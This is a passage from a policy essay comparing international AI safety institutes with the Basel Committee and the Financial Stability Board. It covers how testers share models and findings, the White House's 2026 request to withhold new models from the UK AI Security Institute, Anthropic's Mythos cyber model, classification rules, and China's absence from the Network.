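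Japan could stay in the Basel Committee even though its delegates changed posts quickly, because each new supervisor in the finance ministry inherited the ministry's legal power over banks. At an AI institute without such powers, by contrast, access to models depends more on trust between staff and developers. A new director may have to rebuild some of that trust, and one who leaves after four days has no time to start.

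Long service also helped the Basel delegates get through changes of government. One American attended from 1975 to 1982, under Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan. The UK institute has a fairly good record so far, having survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, then a new prime minister and the abolition of its parent ministry in 2026. The US centre also kept testing models after the change of president in 2025, though with a new name and narrower aims. Its troubles in 2026 came in the middle of a presidential term, so surviving an election does not show that an institute is secure.

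The institutes also cannot rely on obscurity, as the early Basel Committee did. Burnham told MPs in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become more prominent as an issue since he took office in July. Ministers are unlikely to leave testers alone when AI gets this much attention, so a legal guarantee of independence would be more valuable to an AI institute than it was to most of the Committee's founders.

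Publication also matters more to the institutes than it did to bank supervisors. A supervisor seldom published what it knew about a troubled bank, but it could privately demand more capital or close the bank. Most AI institutes cannot order a developer to do anything, so a public report is one of their few ways to put pressure on a company that ignores them. When the White House stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments, it therefore weakened the centre much more than a similar order would have weakened a bank supervisor in 1974.

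## 2024 to December 2026: who shares models and findings with whom

An institute that cannot publish its findings may still be able to share them privately with colleagues abroad, as bank supervisors did with early warnings about weak banks. How freely it can do this depends on the information and who controls it.

| What there is to share | Who controls it | What limits passing it on |
|---|---|---|
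| Access to an unreleased model | The developer | Its agreement with each institute, and pressure from its home government |
| Test methods and software | The institute that wrote them | Very little, unless a test shows how to draw out a dangerous ability |
| Results for a named model | The institute, often with a say for the developer | Confidentiality terms and trade secrets law |
| Incident reports | The developer, then any authority that receives them | Trade secrets law, and security rules if nobody has repaired the flaw |
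| Dangerous details, such as a working cyberattack | Whoever finds them | Classification for national security |

American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets unless another law authorises it. British officials owe companies a duty of confidence, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes leaks that damage security or defence. Neither country has a statute setting out when an AI institute may give a developer's secrets to a foreign institute. In practice the institutes rely on the developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw.

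Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to protect developers' confidential information, but lets it exchange that information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The UK institute and the US centre probably would not qualify, because neither is a regulator. The EU, the only member of the Network with legal powers, may therefore be unable to share confidential information with institutes that lack such powers.

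### Agreements between institutes and with developers

The UK and US governments signed the first agreement between institutes, a memorandum, on 1 April 2024. They promised to take a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, and exchange information across all their work, subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. The reference to contracts meant a developer's confidentiality terms would take priority over the promise to share.

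Developers were willing to share their models at first. When the US centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said it would work closely with the UK institute on feedback to the companies. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports in November and December. In 2025, after the change of US president, both bodies looked for weaknesses in the two companies' safeguards.

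These joint tests are the closest the institutes have come to the college of supervisors that watched BCCI, because two authorities examined the same product and compared their findings. But the tests involved only two countries, and the companies could have refused them. An institute in Japan or Kenya got only what was in the public reports.

Britain's agreement with Canada is newer and more cautious. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, builds on a May 2024 partnership between the two institutes. The governments promised to work on compatible security standards, hold regular exchanges about what frontier models can do and how to test them, and improve how they share information. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

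Britain and Canada announced that they will share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", meaning their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They did not create a separate channel for the institutes, perhaps because a secure one already existed. The announcement does not specify whether Britain could give Canada a developer's unpublished test results without asking the developer first.

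### What should the Network receive?

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide which useful information to share with the Network. An institute should share information by default if it contains no company secrets and if leaking it would neither help someone build more capable AI nor threaten national security. Information that fails either test should be kept from the Network for now, though the institute might share it with a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

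| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Early research results | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Forecasts of abilities and risks | Test results before release |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Detailed test methods | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |
| Lessons from running an institute | Test results after release | Trade secrets, such as a model's parameters |

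Nearly everything the Network has shared so far belongs in the first column, except results for models that were already public. The scheme is a proposal, but it therefore also describes current practice fairly accurately.

Its main weakness is timing. Results move from the third column to the second on the day a model goes on sale, because a leak can then do less commercial damage, but by then a warning is also less useful. A government that learns of a model's hacking ability a month before release, rather than on the day, has more time to get hospitals and power companies to repair their systems. Blunden valued the early Basel meetings for this kind of warning.

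Thurnherr, like Adan and colleagues, worries that developers would then stop cooperating. The paper acknowledges that the calculation would change if institutes could compel developers to cooperate.

The paper also warns that sharing even harmless material can go too far, because if every institute uses the same methods, they may all miss the same danger. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes already use the UK institute's Inspect software, which makes this a practical concern. Institutes can share the software, though, and still write some of their tests independently.

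A 2024 commentary by Adan and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed three tiers of membership with different access to information. Core members would need an established institute and strong cybersecurity, and would get votes and access to everything the Network shared. Associates, mostly governments new to the subject, would see selected material but have no vote. Observers, such as companies and universities, would join particular projects. Britain and the United States would probably hold permanent places in a secretariat, alongside one to three rotating members.

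Adan and colleagues also suggested that members might limit work on national security risks to those that already share intelligence. This group would not match the membership tiers. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so that partnership covers six of the 45 possible pairs of members. France, Japan and South Korea could be core members with full votes and still see less than Canada of the findings on a model's ability to attack computer networks, because their intelligence ties with Washington and London are narrower.

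The Network does not appear to have adopted the tiers. Events in 2026 showed that even a member that belongs to the Five Eyes and has the best-funded institute could not count on access.

### The interruption of September 2026

Mythos 5.1 is a new version of Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that it was the first Anthropic model the UK institute had not been able to test before release. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use it, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

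On 22 September, the day President Trump met Andy Burnham at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and one other person who knew about the request (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

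The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had also helped to halt the US centre's public reports in June. The senior official gave two reasons: the government wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies".

The first reason has some merit. Security researchers normally let a program's owner fix a flaw before they tell others about it, and a model that finds thousands of flaws should be handled with similar care. But the UK institute does not publish working attacks, and its tests help developers strengthen a model's safeguards. The government could also have let the British test the models while asking them to keep particular flaws secret. The second reason is about who should come first, so no security measure would address it.

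The official also described the request as the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's record of testing American models before release, including all of Anthropic's until that month. A policy of making the institute wait would have been new, but the official may have meant only that the US government always reviews such models too.

The three main developers' conduct is only partly known:

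- Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September launches as the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model, but neither company had confirmed this.
- OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and there is no clear public account of whether it withheld GPT-6 Sol and Luna.
- Google DeepMind did not feature in the first reports, though later ones listed it among the companies whose models the institute could test again.

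On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's explanation that Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied privately. Neither the White House nor the companies gave Reuters an immediate comment. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) read the reversal as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work, and noted that Trump's AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents.

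Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic it was probably longer, because more than a month passed between the first report about Mythos 5.1 and the reversal, and the White House must have made its request some time before Politico found out. The reports also do not establish when testers resumed work.

The institute could use the public versions of Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models like any other customer once they were on sale, so for those models it mainly lost time. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, the model with the most obvious security risks, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

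Host authorities in banking had much more leverage than the UK institute. If the American government had asked a New York bank to keep its London branch's books from British supervisors, the supervisors could still have demanded the books and closed the branch if the bank refused. The UK institute could only ask a minister to raise the matter with the American government. The European Union's AI Office would have had more leverage, since it can fine a developer that withholds information about a model on the European market. A developer facing conflicting demands from the AI Office and the American government would then have to defy one of them or keep the model out of Europe.

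The reversal also shows that an alliance can restore access even when there is no legal right to it. Narayan needed only a few weeks, but he was negotiating for one close ally, and the result did not commit the White House to anything in future.

### The Financial Stability Board and Mythos

The financial authorities had faced the same difficulty five months earlier. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 but limited access to a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* reported that roughly 40 to 50 organisations had early access, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan. In Anthropic's tests, the model reportedly wrote a working attack at the first attempt for more than 83 per cent of the flaws it was told to exploit. Bank supervisors had good reason to worry, because many banks run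 old software.

FSB members discussed the model that month, during the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported concern that countries outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had so little access to it. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem, who leads the FSB's risk monitoring, promised to pool what members knew "so that everybody is working with the right information".

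Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), then asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members. Palyekar and Parashuraman (2026), in *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, reported in May that the company would discuss Mythos with finance ministries and central banks. An FSB spokesperson welcomed the engagement.

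A briefing did not include access to the model. At the White House's request, Anthropic had agreed not to distribute Mythos further, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*. So four months before its request about the UK institute, the White House was already influencing which foreigners could examine the model. Large Japanese banks still received it around May. Their supervisors could presumably ask them what they had found with it, which gives an authority with power over banks an indirect way to learn about a model it cannot test.

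It is unclear what the Financial Stability Board (FSB) learned from Anthropic. After a plenary meeting in London on 1 June, the FSB (2026) listed powerful AI models as one of two new developments that had complicated the risks to the financial system. It also warned that banks could cause new problems by fixing flaws too quickly. Its account did not mention a briefing or any access to Mythos.

By the end of August, the FSB had turned its attention from banks to AI developers. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) cautioned governments about the risks of frontier AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes his statement that many governments lacked procedures for managing the development and release of such models. The Financial Stability Board (2026) announced that Bailey had called on authorities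 to support safe release "as a priority", and that it was considering what it could do within its own mandate.

That mandate is narrow. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October the FSB sent the G20 a final set of sound practices for adopting AI, and that it plans more work on the subject next year. The practices are for financial firms that use AI and place no duties on the companies that build it.

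The FSB still had advantages over the Network. Its members were used to sharing sensitive information, its chair could get a developer's attention, and each member could make its own banks act on a warning. Its members discussed the matter within days of the announcement, and it secured the promise of a briefing within weeks. But it did not get the model, and its members' legal powers helped little because they apply only to the financial system. Despite its members' experience as supervisors, the FSB depended on Anthropic and the White House about as much as the AI institutes did.

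### Supervisory secrecy and classification

Financial authorities and security agencies both keep secrets, but their rules have nearly opposite effects on a club. Supervisory secrecy keeps information about a firm from the public so that authorities can share it with each other. British financial law, for example, makes it a crime for officials to disclose what they learn in confidence from a firm. The exceptions depend on the recipient's job, and they include helping foreign regulators with similar duties.

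Access to classified information depends on whether the recipient has security clearance and needs to know, and often on which country the recipient comes from. An American official can mark a document for the Five Eyes only, and a British official who receives it may not pass it to France without American permission. The Basel Committee also wanted recipients to consult the sender before acting on information, but it expected them to act, whereas a security agency may prefer that nobody does if acting would reveal what it knows.

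Some findings about AI should be classified. A method of attack stays dangerous until every vulnerable system has been repaired, whereas a bank's weakness stops endangering others once its supervisor has closed the bank or found it new capital. The victims of a leaked attack may also live in countries that had no part in the leak. Sharing a working attack with a small group of people who can repair the damage is therefore safer than sharing it with ten institutes.

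Sharing becomes harder when officials classify a test's results as well as the attack used in it, as Trump's order of June 2026 allows for hacking tests. An American tester may then be unable to tell a Korean counterpart even that a model has crossed a risk threshold, whereas a supervisor in the Basel Committee could tell any colleague that a bank was in trouble without explaining how they knew. Classification can also divide an institute if some of its experts lack clearance.

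The most serious findings of 2026 were shared through security channels. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was real and affected algorithms now in use. On 2 December, the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption.

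There is no public sign that the Network had any part in this. The US centre or the UK institute may have known, since both test unreleased models, but neither is mentioned in the public accounts. Leaving the Network out was reasonable in one respect, because cybersecurity agencies, rather than testing institutes, maintain a country's encryption. But it also means most of the Network's governments, whose citizens rely on the same encryption, may have had to learn of the problem from a press statement or through their own intelligence contacts.

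Institutes could share a model's general level of ability with all members and leave the details to the agencies that repair systems. Members would have to agree on what the levels mean, which they have not done for any dangerous ability.

### China's absence

Anthropic agreed to brief the FSB, which includes China, according to FStech's *Anthropic to brief financial watchdog on AI cyber risks*. The Network has no Chinese member, though one possible candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese universities and research institutes launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

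The Basel Committee's twelve founding countries were home to banks that did about 90 per cent of international banking. No comparable figure exists for AI, and any figure would depend on what one counted. The Network's members are home to nearly all the developers of the strongest closed models. But Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, so the Network lacks the most important home government for those models.

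This affects access to information less than one might expect, because the UK institute and the US centre can test Chinese open-weight models without permission from Beijing. But they cannot get a warning before release, reports of incidents inside Chinese companies, or a chance to ask for stronger safeguards. For an open model, these are the most valuable things to share, because nobody can recall it after release.

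The tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed would admit particular Chinese experts or organisations as associates or observers. They did not propose full membership because the United States and its allies might refuse to work closely with the Chinese government. Members might also share less with each other if a rival were present. That would be a serious problem for discussions of unreleased models, but a minor one for testing standards, which the Network already publishes.

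The Financial Stability Board is an only modestly encouraging example. American and Chinese officials both belong to it and can discuss a common danger there, but this is not evidence that they share secrets. An American AI developer subject to export controls would have to be careful about what it told a meeting that included Chinese officials.

The Basel Committee did not admit China until 2009, more than twenty years after its first capital accord in 1988. It could wait because Chinese banks did little business abroad at the time, and any that wanted to expand would have had to apply to the authorities in New York or London. A Chinese AI developer, by contrast, can put an open-weight model on the internet without applying to anyone.
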